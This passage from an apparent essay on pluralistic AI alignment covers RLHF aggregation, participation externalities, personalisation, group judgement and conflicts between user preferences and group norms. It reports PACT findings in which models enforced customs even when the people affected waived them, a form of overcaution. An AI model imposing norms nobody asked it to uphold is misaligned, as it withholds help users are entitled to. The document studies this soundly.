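That limit no longer holds when developers penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, as they usually do. Suppose raters mostly compare answers A and B with a popular answer C that the starting model almost never gives. Training then fits the comparisons with C well but the one between A and B badly. B may get a higher reward than A because a tiny minority loves it. The penalty stops the model from switching to C, so it gives B, even though A would be far better on average. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's worst case can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning still keeps it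 at the minimum.

These are worst-case limits, and nobody has measured losses of this size in a real assistant. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that both RLHF and Nash learning tend to produce models that don't reflect the full range of evaluators' views. For example, if a model always gives answer A, the two users who rank A last always get their least preferred answer.

Better data would solve part of the problem. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild assumptions. Developers could then favour answers that treat people more equally, even if that somewhat lowers average satisfaction.

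### One person's effect on everyone else

An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure this with a "participation externality". One person's externality on another is the second person's welfare when the model learns from everyone, minus their welfare when it learns from everyone except the first person. Welfare here is how much better the model's choices are for a person than random choices.

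Gârbacea gives the example of a population in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Suppose there are ten raters, each always picks the kind of answer she prefers, and getting that kind instead of the other is worth 1 to her. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the pooled system gives direct answers 60% of the time. Compared with choosing by coin toss, this gives each of the six who prefer directness a gain of 0.1 and each of the other four a loss of 0.1. If one of the six hadn't taken part, the system would give direct answers five-ninths of the time, and each gain or loss would be about 0.056. Her participation therefore raises the welfare of each person who agrees with her by about 0.044 and lowers the welfare of each person who disagrees by the same amount.

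Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and doing what that rater would choose. A real system might serve the minority worse, because strong optimisation can push a model towards giving the majority's answer nearly every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a rater whose choices are partly random can gain by exaggerating her preferences, so summing reported preferences may reward exaggeration.

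They applied the method to four sets of real choices. The table's second column shows how much of the highest possible total welfare is lost if a randomly chosen person decides each question. The last column shows how closely two estimates of the externalities agreed when each used half of every person's choices, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What people chose between | Welfare lost | Agreement between estimates |
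|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.90 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.39 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.46 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.08 |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. These losses would apply to pooled training only if people always chose consistently and each person supplied the same share of the labels on every question, so they illustrate the effects of RLHF rather than measure them. The externality estimates are reliable only for the kidney data. For the trolley problems, estimates from two halves of the same people's choices were almost unrelated.

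Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from 2,387 people on language models' answers. Pooled training and the model with the highest total welfare both left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone could prevent this, but it lowered average welfare. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences. Maximising total welfare can therefore harm some members of a group, and the group has to decide how much average welfare to give up to prevent that.

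These externalities arise because people share a model, but in the shared-notes example, a colleague who skips her turn leaves the others worse off whichever model they use. Wojtowicz and colleagues' measure can't detect that kind of harm because it records only how well the model's choices match each person's preferences.

### Personalisation as a way round pooling

If one person's ratings make another's answers worse only because they share a model, an obvious remedy is to give them separate models. Gârbacea argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist, and compares it to making shoes in one size for everybody. In the 60/40 example, a personalised assistant could give direct answers to the six and careful ones to the four, so everyone would benefit. She cites the LaMP benchmark, on which personalised models did 15 to 30% better than ordinary ones.

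She also considers the objection that people need shared standards to hold AI systems to account. Like Guan and colleagues, she answers that systems should be personalised only within universal limits. She lists tone as clearly safe to personalise, because it mainly affects the user. That is true of an explanation the user reads alone, but not of a harsh review the user sends to a colleague.

Personalised assistants might serve their users well even if the companies behind them have other aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, give the example of a drug manufacturer whose assistant recommends its own products to doctors. In their model, several such companies each commit to how their assistant will talk to users. Each user then picks the assistant that serves her best, talks to it and decides what to do.

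They prove that if providers can treat each user differently, every user ends up about as well off as she would be with a perfectly aligned model that used only the information the providers have in common. The main conditions are:

1. What a provider wants can be split into separate parts, one for each user's action.
2. Each user's own goals are roughly a mixture of what different providers want from her, with no negative weights.
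3. Users know how well each provider's model would serve them, and choose accordingly.

For example, a doctor may want treatments that are effective and cheap, while one provider profits from effective treatments and another from cheap ones. Her goals are a mixture of the providers' goals, although neither provider shares them. Suppose she were getting poor advice. Either provider could attract her by offering a perfectly aligned model. If neither does, switching to it must not benefit either provider, so it would make her treatments no more effective and no cheaper. But then switching wouldn't benefit the doctor either, which contradicts the assumption that her advice was poor.

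The argument fails if each provider must offer everyone the same model. In Collina and colleagues' counterexample, there are two providers and two users with identical needs. Each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Any model that informed one user would also inform the other, so both providers offer models that reveal nothing. Personalised models would serve both users well.

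The researchers tested the second condition with opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of several models' answers matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. However, they measured average errors, while the proof needs a limit on the largest error. The models also weren't competing for users. The third condition is also doubtful for advice about personal conflicts, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated an approving chatbot more highly than a critical one.

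The most important assumption for shared norms is that each user's welfare depends only on her own action and the facts of her situation, not on what other users do. This excludes the shared-notes example, in which ten faithful assistants could still all advise their users to skip the work.

### When there has to be one rule

Suppose the five users belong to an online forum, and the options are now policies on AI-written replies. Policy A bans them, B allows them with a label and C allows them freely. Three members rank the policies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, as before.

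If these were settings on a private assistant, three members could choose A and two could choose B, and all five would have their first choice. But a forum can't ban AI replies for three members and allow them for the other two, because they all read and answer the same posts. The forum could let members hide replies labelled as AI, which would partly satisfy those who want a ban. They would still belong to a forum that allows AI replies, and the filter would work only if other members labelled theirs.

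The forum therefore has to choose between a policy that a majority prefers and one that nobody ranks last. It would still face this choice with better data about each member or better assistants. Even a perfect measure of how strongly each member felt would settle it only if the members had first agreed to maximize total welfare.

### A group judgement that a tally of conclusions misses

A group also has reasons for its decisions, and these can be lost even when everybody's vote counts equally. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied one such problem, the discursive dilemma. Suppose a forum for people recovering from addiction removes a reply if an AI wrote it and it recommends a dose. All three moderators accept this rule but disagree about a particular reply.

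| Moderator | Did an AI write it? | Does it recommend a dose? | Should it go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each moderator's own answers are consistent. Most of the three moderators think an AI wrote the reply, most think it recommends a dose, and most want to keep it, yet all three accept a rule that AI-written replies recommending a dose should be removed.

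Now suppose that on a different panel, one moderator answers yes to everything and two answer no to everything. That panel also votes two to one to keep the reply, but it has a clear reason, because most of its members think the reply breaks neither part of the rule. A system trained only on votes to keep or remove replies would receive the same data from both panels, so it couldn't learn that one panel had found both faults in the reply and the other had found neither.

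The difference matters when moderators have to explain a decision or apply it to the next case. If the first panel keeps the reply, members may reasonably ask why, since a majority agreed on each ground for removing it. The panel could avoid this by voting only on the two factual questions and letting the rule decide, but it would then remove a reply that two of its three members want to keep. Ben might also be tempted to save the reply by saying that a person wrote it.

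List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected, as they are here, a procedure can't always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. The forum has to relax one of these requirements, for example by letting the factual questions take priority over the conclusion.

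An individualist can correctly reply that the group's judgement still depends entirely on what Ana, Ben and Chloe think, and the dilemma doesn't show that a forum has a mind of its own. But the judgement depends on their views about the reasons and the procedure they have adopted, as well as the outcomes they prefer. Developers who want to represent that judgement would need to collect all of this, whereas standard ratings record only which answer a person prefers, which corresponds to the last column of the table.

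### What deliberation adds

The moderators may resolve their disagreement by talking before they vote. Ben may have missed the sentence about the dose, and Chloe may not know that the same text appeared under three other posts that day. Once they share this information, all three might agree on both questions and on the conclusion. Collecting their ratings separately would have counted Ben's oversight as a preference.

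Discussion can also change how people see their options. If forum members come to see the three policies as running from strict to lenient, and each member prefers policies closer to her favourite, majority votes can't form a cycle, even if members disagree about how strict to be. Some disagreement usually remains even after mediated discussion like the Habermas Machine's, and the group still needs a voting rule to settle it. A confident member may also talk the others out of a correct view.

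Members also learn what to expect of each other, and norms depend on those expectations. In a discussion, each member hears the others promise to label their AI replies and say they would object to anyone who didn't. A company could work out the same policy from the five members' separate ratings and build it into everyone's assistant. But even if it published the result, the members would know only what the others preferred and would have made each other no promises.

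## When a user's preference conflicts with a group's norm, which should the assistant follow?

Suppose the forum's members have promised to label AI-written replies, and one of them asks her assistant for an unlabeled reply. The assistant has to side with her or with the forum, unless it can satisfy both. Language models already make choices like this, and what they choose depends heavily on the model.

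### What models do

A guest in Japan would rather keep her shoes on, but her host expects her to take them off. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a test called PACT from situations like this. They took norms from two collections covering 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o invent a plausible personal reason for departing from each norm. They varied the age, gender and nationality of the two people involved, which gave 318,720 versions. In each, a model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

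With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 mini allowed the preference in 35.8% of cases and a small Llama model in 33.1%, while a small Mistral model almost never did (0.02%). These rates depend on the set-up. In another part of the study, Llama's rate was 74 to 78%, but Llama and GPT were again the most permissive and Mistral the strictest. Telling the models to balance norms and preferences changed most rates by only about one percentage point.

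Borah and colleagues report that the country in the scenario shifted the rate by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for age and 0.7 for gender. Models were more willing to allow preferences in Western and Latin American settings than in much of Asia and the Middle East. They also gave locals less freedom than foreigners. This makes sense for a tourist who can't be expected to know the rule, but it also means a local woman who objects to a custom may get less support than a visitor who finds it inconvenient.

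The stakes made almost no difference overall. Models allowed 24.4% of minor preferences, such as using whichever hand was free, and 23.5% of strong ones, such as those about health or privacy.

PACT is limited because it forces a choice between two actions, whereas a real assistant could explain the custom or suggest a compromise. Most of its results also come from small models, but larger models handle nationality badly too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Mentioning a country often changed a model's answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to those of people in that country.

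### People disagree most about their own culture

Borah and colleagues also gave 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in five countries and asked what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The table shows how often participants chose the personal preference over the norm.

| Participants' country | Would follow the preference themselves | Thought most people would find that appropriate |
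|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

A sizeable minority of participants thought it acceptable to break a norm, even though they had read in the instructions which action followed the local expectation. Brazilians were more willing to break norms than to call doing so appropriate, while South Africans and Americans held themselves to a stricter standard than the one they attributed to others. The sample is small, so the differences between countries may not be reliable.

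The researchers measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more common answer, so a 70–30 split scores 0.70. Agreement was lowest when people judged scenarios set in their own country. People probably know more of the exceptions to their own customs. They may also defer to foreign rules because they don't know when it is safe to ignore them, in which case some of the agreement about other cultures comes from ignorance.

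Models don't capture this disagreement well. GPT-5.4 mini was the best at matching the majority's choice, but the variation in its answers had a correlation of only 0.24 with the level of disagreement among people. An assistant can therefore be right about what most people do without showing its user that many of her neighbours would do something else.

### Approving of a rule and choosing it for oneself

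PACT asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they want an assistant to do. They may also want one thing from their own assistant and another from everybody else's. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found such a split in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), which reports six surveys of Americans about self-driving cars. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would do this, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers in such cases, and said it would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car.

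Similarly, a forum member might want everyone's assistant to label AI-written replies but choose one for herself that lets her leave the label off. The comparison is loose, because few drivers will ever face such a crash, whereas forum members deal with each other every week and can punish rule-breakers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who approve of a rule in a survey will pick an assistant that follows it. If users can switch freely, a company whose assistant upholds group norms may lose customers to one whose assistant doesn't.

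### What developers' rules say

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should act on instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products with Claude) and users, generally trusting them in that order. It should consider everyone else's interests but not follow their instructions. If Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent that side's interests. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot direct it to work against users' basic interests. If a user chooses a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally respect that choice.

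OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions, putting OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Under the spec, the assistant should not promote its own moral agenda, but it should consider the law and the other people affected when it gives advice.

Under both documents, the assistant has to treat a group's norm as an instruction only if someone entitled to instruct it has told it to follow the norm. An employer that supplies the assistant can do this, but a forum or a family usually can't, so their norms count only as facts about people whom the user's actions might affect. The constitution does ask Claude to honour existing institutions and ways of life, but it leaves a lot to Claude's judgement.

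### Letting the user decide within limits

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of control. National or international authorities would set restrictions that nobody can remove, the company that provides the model could add its own, and users would adapt the assistant within these limits.

Supporters of personalisation argue that too few people currently decide how language models should behave. Hundreds of millions of people with different and often irreconcilable values use these models, but the feedback that shapes the models has typically come from fewer than 100 raters, who follow guidelines written by a few developers. Any single standard therefore imposes some people's values on everyone else. Personalisation gives more of the decision to the person affected by the answer.

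In a later article, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) list what users and society could gain and lose from personalisation.

| Level | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency, usefulness, respect for the user's values, autonomy, empathy and companionship | Effort, dependency, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the system as human, loss of privacy |
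| Society | Inclusion, better representation of diverse views, wider participation, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses, environmental harm |

Most of the individual risks of personalisation fall on the user, which is a reason to let her decide whether to take them, but the social risks fall largely on people who have no say in how her assistant behaves. Kirk and colleagues recognise that individual effects become social ones as they accumulate, so that if assistants reinforce the biases of enough users, society becomes more polarised. They also don't assume that users would, on reflection, endorse the results of personalisation.

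Polarisation, which is defined to include a breakdown of social cohesion, is the listed item closest to norm erosion. But a team can lose a norm without its members becoming hostile to each other or dividing into camps. The three tiers also give that team no role in setting the limits. An employer could perhaps act as a provider, but it has no control over the assistant on an employee's own phone.

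### Principles that everyone affected could accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the people whom an AI system affects need fair principles that they can all endorse on reflection, even if they disagree about which moral beliefs are true. One way to look for these principles is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

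*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) criticises two common targets for alignment: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither gives an assistant enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither explains why the people affected should accept what the assistant does. They think the proper target is a set of principles that are produced by a fair process and can vary with the context.

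An assistant should also give weight to people who never use it. A colleague who will suffer if the user gets her way has a claim, and an assistant that ignores it is misaligned even if the user is delighted. The colleague's claim doesn't automatically take priority, since the user has claims too.

A fair process may still produce principles that are hard to apply. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites research in which the stated principles conflicted or favoured neither answer for a substantial share of the preference data. A person or model then has to interpret them. Razeghi adds that auditors who test a model on a fixed set of texts can miss these judgements, because many appear only in the answers the model generates in use.

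People also disagree about which processes are fair. According to CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber ask whether experts or stakeholders should decide. They find that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people commonly think, but they don't think leaving everything to experts would solve the problem either.

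### Letting communities set the rules

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, distrust any process that a powerful company runs. They argue that alignment lets a few institutions decide which views a model repeats and which it suppresses, and that public consultation can make this control look legitimate without changing it. Their example is the public constitution that Huang and colleagues produced; Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

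Peter and Devlin want communities to own part of the system, and illustrate this with characters in video games. A community could train a small add-on for a shared model so that characters based on its members speak in a way they recognise. It could license the add-on to game studios and withdraw the licence if it disliked a story. Members who disagreed could form a subgroup, such as "bankers for Bitcoin" within a community of bankers, and train their own version.

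The best argument for this approach is that members know things about their norms that outsiders don't, including which ones they are still arguing about. The approach also gives a community the power to refuse, which a survey doesn't.

Peter and Devlin don't recommend local control everywhere. They argue that a chatbot that advises voters should have central oversight, with parties and citizens taking part, because separate chatbots for each party could create echo chambers. They also acknowledge that many communities lack the money and skills to train a model, and that people could use respect for local values to justify oppression. In their main example, a community decides how others portray it. Letting a community decide how an assistant treats a member who breaks its norms gives it power over that member, which is harder to justify.

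### Three cases

A technician may not reach into a machine until a colleague has confirmed that it is locked off. The colleague is twenty minutes away, so she asks her AI assistant to complete the confirmation form without him.

Under an oppressive custom in one community, daughters hand their wages to their fathers. A woman there asks for help opening a bank account that her father can't control.

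A newcomer to an addiction recovery forum asks the assistant to write a reply telling a stranger how quickly to cut down a medication. She doesn't know that the forum has a norm against giving such advice.

| Case | User decides within limits | Principles all could accept | Community sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | Completes the form unless the law or the provider forbids it | Refuses, because others rely on the form | Follows the crew's practice, even if that is to skip the check |
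| Oppressive custom | Helps, unless the law forbids it | Helps, because daughters could reasonably reject the custom | Depends on whether daughters have a say |
| Unknown rule | Writes the reply unless the provider's safety rules prevent it | Explains the rule, and leaves out the dose | Leaves out the dose |

In the first case, the technician's autonomy would be a good reason to help her if she were the only person at risk, but somebody on the next shift may trust the form and put a hand in the machine. The community approach does badly if the crew is used to skipping checks, because the crew's practice then becomes the rule without the next shift having a say. The principled approach gives the best answer here, although the assistant has to know whom the check protects.

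An assistant that refuses to falsify the form can still help the technician change the procedure. If the check really is pointless, the assistant can help find someone nearer to confirm the lock today and draft a proposal to change the procedure. The crew and the next shift could then decide to drop the check, so the norm would change with their agreement instead of eroding without it.

In the second case, letting the user decide works well in most places, but the state sets the outermost limit. If national law gives fathers control of their daughters' money, the assistant would have to enforce the custom through restrictions that nobody can remove, unless an international rule protected the daughter. Under the principled approach, the father may have a claim if the household depends on her pay, and the assistant could help her work out a fair contribution, but his disapproval alone doesn't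 give him a claim to her wages.

A community's right to set its own rules is most dangerous when a daughter disagrees with a norm, because fathers may speak for the community. Daughters could in theory form a subgroup, but they would first have to find each other without their families noticing. In PACT, models gave the least freedom to people from the country whose norm was at stake. Models that behave this way would make the daughter's position worse.

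The newcomer may not have a conflict with the forum. She probably wants to help and to be welcome there, so once the assistant tells her about the norm, she is likely to ask for a different reply. If she insists on giving a dose, the risk to the stranger would be a reason to refuse that part even if the forum had no norm against it. If she only wanted to ignore a rule about title formatting, the assistant could tell her about the rule and then do as she asked, because a moderator can easily correct the title.

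These cases suggest that an assistant should give a norm more weight when breaking it would seriously harm people who haven't agreed to the risk, and less when the norm mainly burdens the user. This doesn't settle cases like the shared notes, where each person who skips the work harms her colleagues only a little. Refusing to help one user skip an afternoon's work seems heavy-handed, so in such cases the group probably needs its own agreement.

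### Who may invoke the norm?

If the Japanese host tells her guest to keep her shoes on, the guest does nothing wrong by doing so. Models often fail to account for this. On average, the larger models in PACT allowed the preference only 1.9% of the time when the person affected wanted the norm followed, and 26.2% of the time when both people preferred to ignore it. Even when neither person wanted to follow the custom, the models still chose it almost three-quarters of the time.

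Like the passer-by who had no right to rebuke Jack for leaving Sue behind on their walk, an assistant isn't a party to the agreement. It needs to know on whose behalf it is upholding a norm, and should usually give way when those people waive the norm. The host can waive a rule about her own floor, but the technician's manager can't waive the check for the next shift, because it protects the hands of the workers on that shift.

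An assistant also has to judge whether the norm exists. A manager might write in its instructions that "people here don't complain about overtime", even though the staff complain about it all the time. In tests with conflicting requests from several users, models scored well mostly by respecting rank, which would favour the manager's version. Written rules, past decisions and the views of ordinary members would be better evidence, but an assistant that serves one person will often have none of these.

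### Can members leave?

A forum can reasonably set strict rules partly because people who dislike them can go elsewhere. Leaving a job is much harder, and someone who leaves her family may lose her home. The harder it is to leave a group, the less a member's staying shows that she accepts its norms, and the stronger the case for an assistant that helps her object or leave.

Leaving a group has drawbacks even when it is easy. Peter and Devlin's bankers can split off without much harm because each subgroup gets its own characters. But if forum members who dislike labels leave to start their own forum, those who stay keep their rule and may lose some of their best contributors. A crew can't split over a safety check while both halves use the same machine.

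Users can also switch assistants without leaving the group. If the company's assistant won't complete the form, the technician can use one on her phone that hasn't been given the company's rules. This limits what any single assistant can do to protect a norm, and it recreates the problem with the self-driving cars. Everyone might be safer if all assistants refused, but each person can gain from having one that doesn't. A law could require every assistant to refuse to falsify safety records, but a law covering the unwritten customs of every team would be much harder to write.

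### Is it enough to inform the user?

An assistant could tell its user about the norm, explain whom it protects and then do what she asks. This respects her judgement and avoids making the assistant enforce the norms of every group she belongs to. This approach is often enough for newcomers, and explaining the norm to them also helps pass it on.

Information does less for people who already know the rule. The technician knows about the check and wants to go home. A reminder that her colleague on the next shift will rely on the form might change her mind, but the banner warning people about an agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on their willingness to repair a relationship. A reminder also does nothing for the next shift if she skips the check anyway. For the woman opening a bank account, a reminder of what her community expects wouldn't help and could feel like more pressure to obey.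 She may need information about her legal rights instead.

The assistant must also describe norms accurately. If it tells a Brazilian user that people in her country always follow a custom, when 42% of them would follow their own preference, she may conform because she wrongly expects everyone else to. Her conformity makes the custom look more popular to her neighbours. An accurate estimate could free them all from a custom that few of them support. But it could also end a useful norm that is already weakening, if the assistant tells each wavering member how many others have stopped following it.
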